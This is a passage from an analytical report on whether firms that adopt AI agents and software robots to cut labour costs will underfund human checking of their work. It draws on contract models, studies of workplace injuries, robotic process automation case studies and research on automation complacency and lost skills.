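Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled this problem for public services such as prisons. A provider can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. The contract is too vague to rule out the cost cuts or to pay for the improvements. A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving, while the client bears the drop in quality. To get paid for an improvement, the contractor has to renegotiate, and the model assumes that it then receives half the gain.

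Suppose a cut in checking would save the contractor $1,000, take $300 of effort to arrange and reduce the value of the service by $800. The contractor gains $700 and makes the cut, although the two sides together lose $100. Now suppose an improvement would be worth $1,000 and take $600 of effort. The contractor would receive only $500, so it doesn't make the improvement, although the two sides together would have gained $400.

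An employee in the same model needs the owner's approval for either change, and the owner takes the drop in quality into account. This prevents excessive cuts, but it also gives employees less reason to look for savings or improvements. Contractors therefore always cost less in the model, but their quality may be higher or lower. It is higher when cost cuts do little damage and the contractor's stronger incentive to make improvements outweighs that damage.

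The model may understate the harm from cutting checks. Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, but they acknowledge that real cuts can, and give untrained prison guards as an example. Dropping a $1.50 review that prevents $5.60 of losses, as in the flagged cases earlier, is such a cut.

Competition could solve the problem. If customers can judge quality for themselves and many suppliers compete at every quality level, a supplier that cuts too far has to accept a lower price. Hart and colleagues show that suppliers then have exactly the right incentives. They think customers can judge quality for most goods but probably not for health care. A client of an invoice-processing company is somewhere in between, because it will hear about late payments but may not know that nobody read the invoices.

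### Cost pressure and workplace injuries

Nobody appears to have tested these models on spending to oversee AI agents. Spending on workplace safety is a reasonable comparison because it is also an immediate expense that prevents losses that are uncertain, delayed and hard to attribute.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. They found that injuries at the same workplace rose after the parent company took on more debt. An increase in debt of one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between firms, was associated with a 5.6% higher injury rate the following year. Debt taken on after the injuries showed no such relationship, which is some evidence that the injuries did not cause the debt.

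Debt could still be a sign of something else, such as poor management. So Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash some firms had, comparing the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones:

- In 2004, the US let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injury rates fell at companies that had such profits.
- In 2008, injury rates rose at companies with a lot of debt to renew just after credit dried up.
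- When oil prices rose, injury rates fell at non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers.

For a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, the effects ranged from 8.4% to 11.9% of the average injury rate. The three tests have different weaknesses. In the credit crisis test, injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 firms. When the researchers compared workplaces only within the same industry, the tax result was statistically significant in only one of the two types of model. Still, unrelated flaws are unlikely to have pushed all three results in the same direction.

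Cohn and Wardlaw measured injuries rather than safety spending, which they say companies generally don't track. Safety specialists told them that budgets were an important obstacle, so reduced spending is a plausible explanation, but it is an inference.

Other studies show that pressure on costs need not harm safety. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity firms bought listed companies. University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. The earlier results would suggest that injuries would rise, since private equity owners have a reputation for cutting costs and usually borrow heavily to buy a company. Injuries may have fallen because these owners hope to sell the company and care what a buyer will find.

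Plenty of money doesn't guarantee safety either. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* reports that injuries in US metal mines rose with metal prices, because time spent on safety meant giving up more valuable production. Injuries fell after events that brought in cash without making production more valuable. An accounts department with a growing backlog might likewise check its agent's work less because checking takes time from clearing the backlog, no matter why it bought the agent.

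### When doing the work gets cheaper faster than checking it

Catalini and colleagues, whose claim that unverified deployment will become "privately rational" came up earlier, base it on two costs. They arrange all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest. In the core model, the cost of automating task i is:

Cost to automate = i ÷ K

Here K stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that AI can draw on. The cost of verifying the result is:

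Cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

In this formula, w is the wage, t is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right, and S is the stock of human experience. t may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a new company. An experienced person can often judge the outcome sooner, so more experience lowers the cost.

Firms automate a task when that costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than B, their verification budget. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the difference between the share of tasks worth automating and the share firms can afford to verify. Suppose 40% of tasks are worth automating and firms can afford to verify 60%. If K doubles, the share worth automating rises to 80%, while the share firms can afford to verify stays at 60%. At least 20% of tasks are then worth automating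 but too expensive to verify.

A firm may still use agents for those tasks because it saves wages on every case and may expect its share of any loss to be smaller than the cost of checking. The firm that bore $50 of a $150 error faced the same calculation, which here applies to a growing share of the economy.

Several of the paper's results follow logically from its set-up:

- As K grows without limit, agents can do every task cheaply, but the verified share can't exceed the share that people can afford to check.
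- If automation removes the routine work on which juniors learn, and no other practice replaces it, experience declines and verification becomes more expensive.
- If each firm bears only part of the losses, firms verify too little. In this part of the model, one firm's checking also helps others, for example through shared tools.
- A firm's best verification budget rises with the share of the loss it bears and with the number of agents it uses.

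The last of these conflicts with the paper's general message, since it means that a firm has more reason to verify when it uses more agents, as long as it bears some of the loss.

The model assumes that execution gets cheaper faster than checking. K appears in the formula for execution but not in the one for checking, so growth in computing power widens the gap by construction. The core model also takes wages, the verification budget and the growth of K as given. Catalini and colleagues do consider AI verification, which gets cheaper as K grows and so appears to close the gap, but they then assume a large penalty for blind spots shared by the AI doing the work and the AI checking it. In the tests of AI checkers described earlier, shared errors were common on some tasks and much less common on others, so the size of that penalty is an open question. Catalini and colleagues also describe their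 analysis of why markets would deploy too many agents as a sketch that awaits full treatment.

Checking can also stay cheap without AI checkers. Catalini and colleagues note that people can verify some results, such as mathematical proofs, without understanding how the AI found them. Much office work allows similar checks, such as comparing a total with a purchase order. Where people do have to read the output, reviews would have to become much more expensive before a firm stopped doing them. In the invoice example, reviewing a flagged case costs $1.50 and prevents $5.60 of losses, so the cost would have to almost quadruple.

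In this model, a savings target could lower the budget B if managers treat verification as one more wage cost to reduce. More tasks would then go unchecked, even if the technology stayed the same. Catalini and colleagues don't model motives, so this is an extension of their argument.

### Reputation, repeat customers and learning from losses

Checking too little may eventually hurt a firm, which would weaken all of these arguments. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by including damage to reputation among the losses that lead a firm to check.

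Firms seem to bear some of the cost of poor safety. Cohn and Wardlaw found that an injury rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1% lower company value the next year. They estimate the cost at about $99,000 an injury, but advise taking that figure "with a grain of salt". Poor management could also explain part of the relationship. If the estimate is roughly right, firms let injuries rise when money was short even though they would bear much of the cost themselves. A firm that needs cash now may give little weight to a later loss.

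Concern for reputation also restrains a firm only if outsiders can see what it does. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms followed by more stock analysts, and managers at those firms were more likely to discuss safety when presenting their results. Injuries leave official records, but outsiders have no comparable way to see how many invoices a firm pays without anyone reading them.

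The risk of losing repeat customers can be a stronger restraint, and a few departures may be enough. Suppose the firm has no way to flag risky cases and each error costs it $50 directly. Full review becomes worthwhile if the expected loss per error rises by about another $44. If a customer is worth $1,000 in future profit, the firm would reach that point by losing 4.4% of the customers affected by errors. This restraint is weaker when people can't easily leave or don't know about the error. A supplier that depends on one large buyer may put up with late payments for years, and someone whose insurance claim an agent wrongly rejected may never find out.

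Learning from losses works well when errors are frequent and soon discovered. A firm that makes 200 payment errors a month will hear about many of them and can correct its estimate of the error rate. Rare and expensive errors are much harder to learn from. Suppose one case in 500,000 leads to a loss of $1 million, all of which the firm bears. The average loss is $2 a case. If a review costs $1.50 and catches 80% of these errors, it prevents an average loss of $1.60, so reviewing every case is worthwhile. But a firm that handled 10,000 cases a month and reviewed none of them would have about a 62% chance of seeing no such loss in its first two years. It would then have a record of savings and no sign that skipping review was a mistake.

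## What robotic process automation rollouts did with monitoring and exceptions

Before AI agents, firms often bought robotic process automation (RPA) to save back-office labour. RPA is probably the best-documented earlier case of firms automating office work largely to save on wages. Researchers visited some firms and described who ran the robots, who handled the cases the robots rejected, and which checks the firms dropped.

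The evidence is skewed towards successful rollouts. Much of it comes from a series of case studies by researchers at the London School of Economics, sponsored by Blue Prism, a leading seller of RPA software. Two of the researchers, Lacity and Willcocks, later wrote in *Becoming Strategic with Intelligent Automation* (2021) that they "initially studied known successes" to find out whether the technology delivered anything. When they looked for failures, they relied on software sellers and consultants to identify them. The two largest cases described here were also far from typical. In a 2020 Deloitte survey cited by Lacity and Willcocks, only 13% of organisations had more than 50 robots.

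### O2 and the order check

Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, studied the British mobile network O2. By 2009 O2 had moved most of its back-office work to a contractor in India, which had 375 full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) doing it, compared with 50 in Britain. Indian wages and the volume of work were both rising. Wayne Butterfield, who ran the back office, wanted to halve the number of FTEs, the average response time, and the number of calls from customers whose requests had gone wrong. Cutting labour costs was therefore a leading motive, but not the only one.

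By April 2015 O2 had more than 160 robots, counting each software licence as one robot. They handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35% of the back office's total, and were estimated to save hundreds of full-time equivalents. Calls from customers following up on their requests fell by more than 80% a year, so service seems to have improved, at least in speed.

O2 did this with three developers of its own. Lacity and colleagues do not count the staff who handled the robots' exceptions or checked their results, so the figure does not show that three people oversaw the work of hundreds. Butterfield could state the savings much more precisely, "to the zero point zero zero of an FTE", because the contractor's system recorded how long each task took.

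O2, which had a savings target, also cut some human checks, but not because of the robots. Before rolling out any robots, it reviewed its processes for steps that added nothing and found that staff were still checking whether orders had gone out. The order process was 99.99% accurate, and Butterfield called the check "a really pointless process".

The cut looks sound. At 99.99% accuracy, one order in 10,000 fails. If a quick check costs $0.10 and catches 80% of failures, it saves money only when a failed order costs more than $1,250. When a phone never leaves the warehouse, O2 has to pay for a second delivery and a telephone call and perhaps loses some goodwill, which probably costs much less than that. The customer will also notice and complain, so O2 would find out if the failure rate rose.

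Butterfield also said that staff went through hundreds of thousands of orders and might find one that had not gone out. At 99.99% accuracy, 200,000 orders would contain about 20 failures. Butterfield may have been speaking loosely, or the process may have been more than 99.99% accurate. The checkers may also have been missing most of the failures. That would be another reason to drop the check, but it would also cast doubt on the accuracy figure if the figure came from the checkers.

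The same accuracy would not justify dropping every check. If an error could send $50,000 to the wrong bank account, a $0.10 check would prevent an average of $4 in losses. The 99.99% figure also dates from before O2 gave order processing to robots, so O2 needed to measure accuracy again afterwards.

One error at O2 shows why. When O2 first took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered it several times. A clerk would probably have realised that they wanted only one phone, but the robot shipped several. O2 had lost the checking that clerks did as they worked. The separate check it had dropped looked for orders that had not gone out, so it probably wouldn't have caught this error. Butterfield said that after completely removing people from such processes, O2 had to add "common sense" rules that it had not needed before.

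When a customer changed SIM card, O2 staff used to verify that a bar had been removed from the account. O2 also dropped this check once software removed the bar. Lacity and colleagues treat this as obvious, but it makes sense only if the software rarely fails or if failures are noticed quickly. A customer whose phone stays barred will presumably call, so O2 may well have been right, but the case study gives no failure rate to settle the question.

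### Two controllers and 300 robots

*Robotic Process Automation* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015), part of the LSE series, reports that two people in a control room ran 300 robots at a large European energy supplier, which asked not to be named. The robots did the work of about 600 people and processed a million transactions a month.

If each controller worked 160 hours a month, the controllers together had a little over a second for each transaction, which was too little to review individual outputs. Their job was monitoring. They planned the day's work, switched on the right number of robots, passed reports and exceptions to the departments concerned, and raised the alarm when something looked wrong. Other people did the rest of the oversight.

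The central robot team had about nine people, including the two controllers and four developers. Three other business units had teams of two to four. That makes 15 to 21 people, or one for every 29 to 40 workers whose jobs the robots did. An executive at an RPA provider compared the two controllers with the seven to ten managers that a human workforce might need. That comparison leaves out the rest of the robot team and the people in the departments who handled exceptions.

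The utility's meter readings show how many such people there could be. Before the robots, the process worked like this:

1. Customers or hired meter readers sent in readings, thousands of them a day.
2. An old mainframe system tested whether each reading was possible. If a reading was lower than the previous quarter's, for example, the customer would have had to be supplying electricity to the grid.
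3. If the reading passed, the utility sent a bill.
4. If it failed, it went to a group of 25 to 30 people, who corrected it by applying rules or using their judgement.

In about 2008 the utility put robots between the mainframe and the group. The robots corrected the readings that fixed rules could handle and passed the rest, which needed judgement, to the group. The business case called for cutting FTEs by about 60%, to 10 to 12 people. This one process, out of about 25 that the utility eventually automated, would still need five or six times as many people as the control room.

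The 25 to 30 people were already handling the exceptions of an automated system, the mainframe, so the robots replaced human oversight rather than the original clerical work. Whether the utility cut too much oversight depends on how often the robots corrected a reading wrongly, since a wrong correction could produce a wrong bill. Lacity and colleagues call the project highly successful but give no error rate. They also report that total complaints fell by more than 25% in 2014, but the utility had brought in hundreds of extra staff to clear a backlog of late bills, so the fall wasn't all due to the robots.

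Exceptions take longer than ordinary cases, so managers can easily plan for too few staff. Lacity and Willcocks describe a company where staff processed 12 healthcare claims an hour before automation and about seven afterwards, because only the complex claims were left. Suppose a department spends 100 hours on 1,200 claims and robots then take over 70% of them. The other 360 claims would need 30 hours at the old speed, but about 51 at seven an hour. If a manager had cut staff time to 30 hours, the backlog would grow, and the staff would look unproductive or have to rush. The healthcare company adjusted its targets and pay to account for the slower pace.

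The utility planned for too few people when it installed a new enterprise system, a suite of software for running its operations. The business case projected huge savings in full-time-equivalent staff, but many tasks still needed manual work and the utility ended up short of staff. It used software robots to fill the gap rather than hire everyone it needed. This is the clearest example among the LSE cases described here of a forecast that overestimated staff savings, but the forecast was for the enterprise system, not the robots.

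### The four people who watched the robots

C TWO, which sells software for supervising robots, says that Telefónica's German company, O2 Telefónica, employed four people full time to monitor its robots from 8 am to 6 pm, change their priorities and repair failures. The LSE researchers studied Telefónica's British company, and their account doesn't mention any such monitoring staff. The four people in Germany cannot be added to the British company's three developers.

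The figure also comes from a single manager, Klaus Paul, quoted in marketing by C TWO, which has an interest in making the old arrangement look wasteful. In *Success story about Robotic Process Automation (RPA) in Germany*, an article on Telefónica's website, Paul confirms that the company uses the software but does not mention the four employees. C TWO also says the software was installed in 2021 and claims more than 100,000 automated interactions a day, but Paul says the company chose it in 2022 and gives 60,000 to 90,000 cases a day.

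Four people could still plausibly have monitored all the robots. Paul says there were 116 robots in 2020 and 250 in 2022, so each person would have looked after between 29 and 63, compared with 150 per person at the utility. The German robots were partly unreliable, which may explain the difference. Each failure took at least five to ten minutes to repair, and robots that failed while the team was out of the office stood idle.

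According to C TWO, its software now fixes 90% of routine failures, and the company has retrained the four people who monitored the robots as developers. This is a real cut in human monitoring, and perhaps a sensible one, since waiting for a program to crash is a poor use of people's time. But the account covers only robots that stop or fall behind, and gives no figures for robots that finish the job and get it wrong, as the British robot did when it shipped the extra iPhones.

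### Exceptions at KAS Bank

KAS Bank, a Dutch bank that served institutional investors, turned to RPA in 2016 as part of a cost-reduction programme. It had already streamlined its processes and outsourced some of its IT. For *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, Oshri and Plugge (2021) interviewed 15 people there, from managers to a programmer. By then five robots were running 20 financial processes.

The robots left a lot for people to do. The bank wanted a robot to handle 2,000 financial transactions a week, but 20% of transactions in a trial came out as exceptions. At that rate, staff would have 400 exceptions a week to sort out, which would take 40 hours if each took six minutes. Most exceptions came from missing or incorrect data, such as letters in a field meant for numbers. The project team had assumed that incoming data would suit the robots, and the bank had not fully assessed how automation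 would affect staff.

Staff also had to check the robots' reports before the bank sent them to clients. The bank later set up a central group to decide who owned each robot, control access and keep incompatible duties separate. Every two months, employees reviewed how many tasks the robots had completed and why others had failed. The bank made hardly any staff redundant.

The bank adopted robots to cut costs, but it kept people reviewing the robots' output and added new controls. It may have had little choice, because it had to show clients that it met financial and IT standards. Its aims also changed, and later automation projects sought to improve quality. Oshri and Plugge do not report how many hours the bank spent on oversight or how many errors got through, so we can't tell from their study whether the oversight was sufficient.

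Handling exceptions was also a worse job for some people than the work it replaced. Staff who had entered whole records were now told to fix single mistakes, and could see little of the data behind them. Some began investigating causes and redesigning the process, but others found the work discouraging and looked for something else to do, so a bank could lose good exception handlers without cutting any posts.

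### Costs that business cases missed

Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, set out to balance the favourable accounts by asking professionals about the drawbacks of using RPA in accounting. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* lists five problems:

- Firms use robots as a quick fix for faulty systems instead of repairing the systems.
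- People can easily set up robots without adequate oversight, which can lead to unauthorised activity and data breaches.
- Firms often underestimate the full cost, including maintenance and security.
- Firms find it hard to balance central control with the freedom of departments to try things.
- Employees come to rely on the robots and may forget how to do the work by hand.

At O2, Butterfield ran the first robot trial without telling the IT department. The robot worked so fast that the fraud and security team began looking for an intruder. Butterfield nearly lost the job over it but later told the researchers, "I'd probably do it again." The company's ordinary fraud monitoring had caught the robot because it behaved so unlike a person, and a slower one might have gone unnoticed.

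Eulerich and colleagues looked for problems, while the LSE researchers first looked for successes, so neither body of work shows how common each outcome was. In another interview study, *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024) point out that most research has covered the technology's potential and benefits and that few studies have examined its difficulties.

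A firm could easily underestimate the cost of maintaining its robots. At the utility, someone had to reconfigure a robot whenever a program it used gained a new button or menu item. *Burned by the bots*, by consultants at McKinsey, also lists upgrades and security. Christopher Surdak, interviewed in getAbstract's *This Process is Relentless and You Will Either Adapt or Die*, put the price of a robot's licence at about $10,000 a year and called the people who support it "extremely expensive". He argued that firms are used to examining big software purchases closely, but robots are cheap enough to buy one or two at a time.

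The cost of support also depends on scale. If a support employee costs $60,000 a year, a firm with one robot that takes up a quarter of that person's time spends $15,000 on support, more than the licence costs. At the same salary, the utility's 15 to 21 people would cost $3,000 to $4,200 per robot, because they shared out the work and reused parts of earlier automations. The salary is hypothetical and the other numbers come from different places, but a small firm that budgeted for support at the utility's ratio would probably set aside too little.

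A business case may leave out some of the cost of staffing the robots. O2 compared RPA with a more conventional automation system and projected a net gain of nearly £1 million over three years from RPA and none from the other system, mainly because the conventional system needed IT developers. O2 staffed its robots by moving people from its process-improvement team, with "zero effect on the Back Office budget". The budget may not have changed, but those people stopped improving processes, and that work was presumably worth something. The utility, by contrast, counted its robot team's wages along with licences, hardware and IT services.

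A popular way of reporting savings can also hide the time spent on oversight. Lacity and Willcocks recommend reporting "hours back to the business", the time people would have needed to do the tasks that robots now do. The US tax advisory business of EY, an accounting firm, reported 800,000 such hours in 18 months, equivalent to 400 full-time employees at 2,000 hours each. By this definition, the figure doesn't subtract time spent on oversight. If people spent 100,000 hours watching the robots and dealing with their exceptions, the firm would still report 800,000 hours, although it had gained only 700,000.

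In a survey of nearly 800 executives for Bain & Company's *Intelligent Automation* (2020), 44% said their automation projects had not delivered the savings they expected. Unplanned oversight could be part of the reason, but Bain did not measure it and blamed competing priorities and a lack of money, skills and coordination. It also noted that automation often takes over only a fraction of each person's work. If ten people each save an hour a day, they save more hours between them than one full-time employee works, but the firm can't cut a post until it reorganises their work.

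Some companies withdrew robots and returned the tasks to people, according to interviews with managers in *Rolling Back to Manual Work* (Modliński, Kedziora and colleagues, 2022). The reasons included too much enthusiasm at the start, fear of robots, faults in the code, and changes in the law or in supply. Companies did not seem to realise that they might have to withdraw a robot until it happened to them. Modliński told Science in Poland, in *Scientists investigate trend of people taking over jobs of robots*, that everyone in the study still considered RPA efficient. Even a satisfied user may therefore need people who can take a task back, but a firm whose business case assumes a permanent saving is unlikely to pay to keep them.

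### Whether the motive made a difference

*RPA satisfaction*, by the outsourcing and automation research firm Horses for Sources (HfS), concludes that satisfaction is much higher when firms aim to improve processes than when they aim to eliminate costs. If cost-cutting firms did skimp on oversight, that might help explain the difference.

The survey compares satisfaction with RPA across business functions, such as finance and marketing, and HfS infers firms' motives from the function, so the data do not show whether motive affected satisfaction. In finance and accounting, where HfS thinks sellers had promised quick staff cuts, only 40% of firms were satisfied with RPA's direct effect on costs, but half were satisfied with its value to the business. Finance was also the most common place to use robots, while marketing departments had been slow to adopt them, so the marketing results may come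 from a few enthusiasts.

A proper comparison would group firms that use robots for the same work by their reasons for buying them. Even then, satisfaction would be a poor guide to oversight. A firm that hoped to cut ten jobs but cut only two will be unhappy even if it checks the robots' work well, and a firm that checks nothing may be satisfied until it discovers the errors.

By contrast, the HfS author told a reader that case studies with cost savings of 40% applied only to "a handful of customers who invested in a governance capability". If so, the firms that saved most were also the ones that paid to manage their robots properly. The author gave no data, and firms with many robots would probably have both large savings and a team to run the robots.

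One case in the LSE series connects motive with monitoring. In *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging*, Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015) studied a company that processed insurance paperwork for Lloyd's of London and other insurers. They found that Xchanging did not buy software robots primarily to save labour, and they thought its broader aims had brought learning and acceptance that less successful projects lacked. Xchanging also had performance reports in place when its first four automated processes went live in 2014. Willcocks and colleagues call this unusual among the rollouts they had seen, which suggests that even successful adopters often started without such reports.

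Broader aims may have led Xchanging to monitor its robots more closely, but it might well have monitored them closely even if it had bought them only to save wages. The company had long used Six Sigma, a method for measuring and reducing defects, and the project's leader, an expert in it, credited that background for the monitoring.

The four firms differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of motive:

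| Firm | Main aims | Robots | People reported as building or running them | Work left to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O2 (UK) | Half the staff, faster responses, fewer complaint calls | More than 160 | 3 developers | Not reported |
| European utility | Lower costs, better customer service | 300 | 15 to 21 | Meter readings that needed judgement |
| KAS Bank | Lower costs, later better quality | 5 | Not reported | 20% of transactions in a trial |
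| Xchanging | Continuous improvement, with lower costs as one aim | 27 | 20 at various times | About 7% of cases |

The staff figures are not comparable, because O2's covers only developers and Xchanging's includes people who worked on the project part-time. A high share of work left to people does not prove careful oversight either. KAS Bank's 20% mostly reflected poor data, while Xchanging's 7% included cases that its staff did not want robots to handle. At 70,000 cases a month, that 7% still left about 4,900 for people to handle.

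No known RPA study has related firms' motives to what they spent on oversight. In the four cases, firms with strong cost motives kept some human oversight. However, all four firms had agreed to be studied, and a firm that had stopped checking its robots would have had less reason to agree.

Job cuts do not show how much oversight a firm lost either. Lacity and Willcocks surveyed 124 senior managers in 2017, and only 22% reported laying off employees because of automation, while 31% had reduced their reliance on outside service providers. Among the 60 users of automation they surveyed in 2018, the figures were 15% and 43%. At O2, the Indian contractor had a few hundred fewer people on the automated processes. O2's clerks would probably have caught the duplicate iPhone orders. If contractors' staff had been catching similar errors as they worked, a client could lose those checks without laying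 off anyone or cutting anything that its own budget listed as oversight.

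## Why the people left to watch catch fewer errors

A firm's oversight can weaken even if it keeps all its reviewers. In the earlier invoice example, people review 1,000 flagged invoices a month at a cost of $1,500. Those invoices contain 140 errors, and the reviewers catch 80% of them, or 112. If the same people became less attentive and caught only 40%, or 56, the firm would pay the same wages but lose another $2,800 a month to missed errors.

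Inattentive review is also harder to justify. If reviewers notice only 40% of errors, the break-even error rate doubles from 3.75% to 7.5%. A manager who saw how few errors reviewers were catching might cut most of the reviews, although finding out why they had stopped noticing errors might be cheaper.

Much of the early research on this problem concerned pilots and industrial plant operators, who had to watch automation decades before most office workers did.

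### The work that automation leaves behind

In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

Watching is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, people can click an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

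The person watching may also be unable to tell whether the machine is right. Firms often install automation because it does a job faster than people can, or takes more into account. Nobody can then check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and is therefore likely to miss an AI agent's plausible errors.

Taking over from a machine takes more skill than the ordinary work did, because something has already gone wrong. But skills fade without practice, and so does the operator's sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. People who had to take over suddenly from a machine had no chance to do this. Early automated plants got by because the people watching them had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned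 that later operators would not have those skills. A firm that turns its invoice clerks into reviewers starts with people who know the work, but their replacements may never have processed an invoice.

Automation can also hide its own failures. A control system may keep correcting for a fault until the fault is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Rule-based robots usually fail obviously, but AI agents often don't.

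Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. This conflicts with a business case in which spending on people falls as the software improves. Her argument drew on other researchers' studies and on industrial experience, mostly in settings where an operator may have only seconds to react. A reviewer in an accounts department usually has longer, so her points about attention and lost skill are more relevant there than her points about speed.

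### Steady automation and a second task

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the effect on attention directly by having 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

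After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures. Overall, they caught about a third of the failures, while people whose system kept changing caught about four-fifths. Trust earned by a good system doesn't fully explain this, because some people in the constant condition had a poor system throughout.

Participants whose only task was to watch for malfunctions, however, noticed them efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. People were evidently able to spot the failures, but missed them when steering and fuel management competed for their attention.

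*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation complacency affects both experts and beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias, which can make people miss problems the automation did not point out, also affects both groups. It can affect teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. A firm therefore can't solve the problem just by appointing an experienced reviewer, telling staff to be careful or asking for a second signature.

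Firms often save labour by dividing the attention of the people who are left, which tends to create the conditions that produced complacency in the flight simulator. Suppose an agent takes over half of a clerk's work. The firm saves nothing until it either cuts a post or gives the clerk something else to do. If it cuts posts, each remaining person has more automation to watch, as at the European utility where two people ran 300 robots. If it gives the clerk other work, the person watching the agent now has a second task.

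This link between staffing and complacency is an inference. Parasuraman and colleagues varied people's other tasks, but not how many machines each person watched or the employer's reasons for the arrangement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing work to agents, calls it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

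Someone who does nothing but monitor for eight hours might miss as much as someone with too many duties. The people who did well with a single task worked in half-hour sessions, which is about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch a quiet display.

### When it makes sense not to look

A reviewer may also decide that checking is not worth the effort, because reviewers usually get little of the benefit.

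*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI. In the model, workers delegate too much whenever they value the effort saved more than the organisation loses. For example, if handing over a task leaves the organisation $2 worse off after expected errors, but saves the worker effort they value at $3, the worker hands it over.

*Delegation and Verification under AI*, another theoretical paper, shows that small differences in how well people catch errors can have large effects on how much they check. Suppose an agent is wrong 2% of the time, a missed error is as bad for the reviewer as losing $100 in reputation or bonus, and each check takes effort that feels like losing $1.50. Checking is then worthwhile for the reviewer only if it catches more than 75% of errors, so someone who catches 76% will check everything while someone who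 catches 74% will check nothing. The paper shows that weaker reviewers can become less valuable to their employer in this way, even if AI raises the basic success rate and nobody is biased.

Extra duties would raise that threshold, leaving more people below it. If a busier reviewer valued the effort of a check at $1.80, checking would be worthwhile only for someone who caught more than 90% of errors. Checking would drop suddenly after a modest increase in workload.

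Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an employer who can give the final decision to a person or to an AI. People have more reason to gather information when their decision counts, so an employer who wants that effort may do best to give a person the authority, even if the AI's choices would suit the employer better. The employer may even prefer a less reliable AI. By the same reasoning, a reviewer whose rejections a manager routinely overrules has little reason to read closely.

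Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who assessed job applications with help from AI of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, followed its recommendation more often, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, which fits the finding that expertise does not protect people from complacency.

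A better agent can still be worth buying. An accounts department that lets most invoices through without review gets the full benefit of the better agent on those invoices. But firms may be wrong to assume that reviewers will be as careful with the new agent as they were with the old one. A better agent makes fewer errors, but reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% while the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 40%, the share of reviewed cases that go out with an error rises from 0.4% to 0.6%.

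### The accountants who could not do without the software

Reviewers can also miss errors because they no longer know what a correct result looks like. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to automate an accounting process. When the firm replaced the software with a less automated program, its accountants could no longer carry out the process, and the firm's work suffered.

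Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a loop. As accountants relied more on the software, they became complacent. They were less aware of what the process involved, did less to keep up their knowledge, and examined the results less carefully. Their skills then declined. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things."

Managers became complacent too. The software produced the accounts, so neither they nor the staff had an obvious sign that skills were missing. The loss became clear only after the firm withdrew the software and needed those skills. Until then, the firm would have seemed to have enough accountants if judged by headcount.

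People often lose skills to machines without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of drivers who can't change gear by hand because their cars are automatic. The loss matters when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand. An employee who approves an agent's invoices is in that position, because the approval is supposed to show that someone who knows enough has judged the invoice.

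The study covers one firm and examines how it lost skills, not how many errors it missed. The researchers later presented their explanation to professional accountants to see whether it applied more widely. The case doesn't show that a firm trying to save wages loses skills faster than others, but such a firm might be less willing to pay people to practise work the software already does.

### Checking what an agent did

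AI agents can also be difficult to oversee because a reviewer may have to check a long series of actions as well as a result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web and showed a record of its steps with screenshots.

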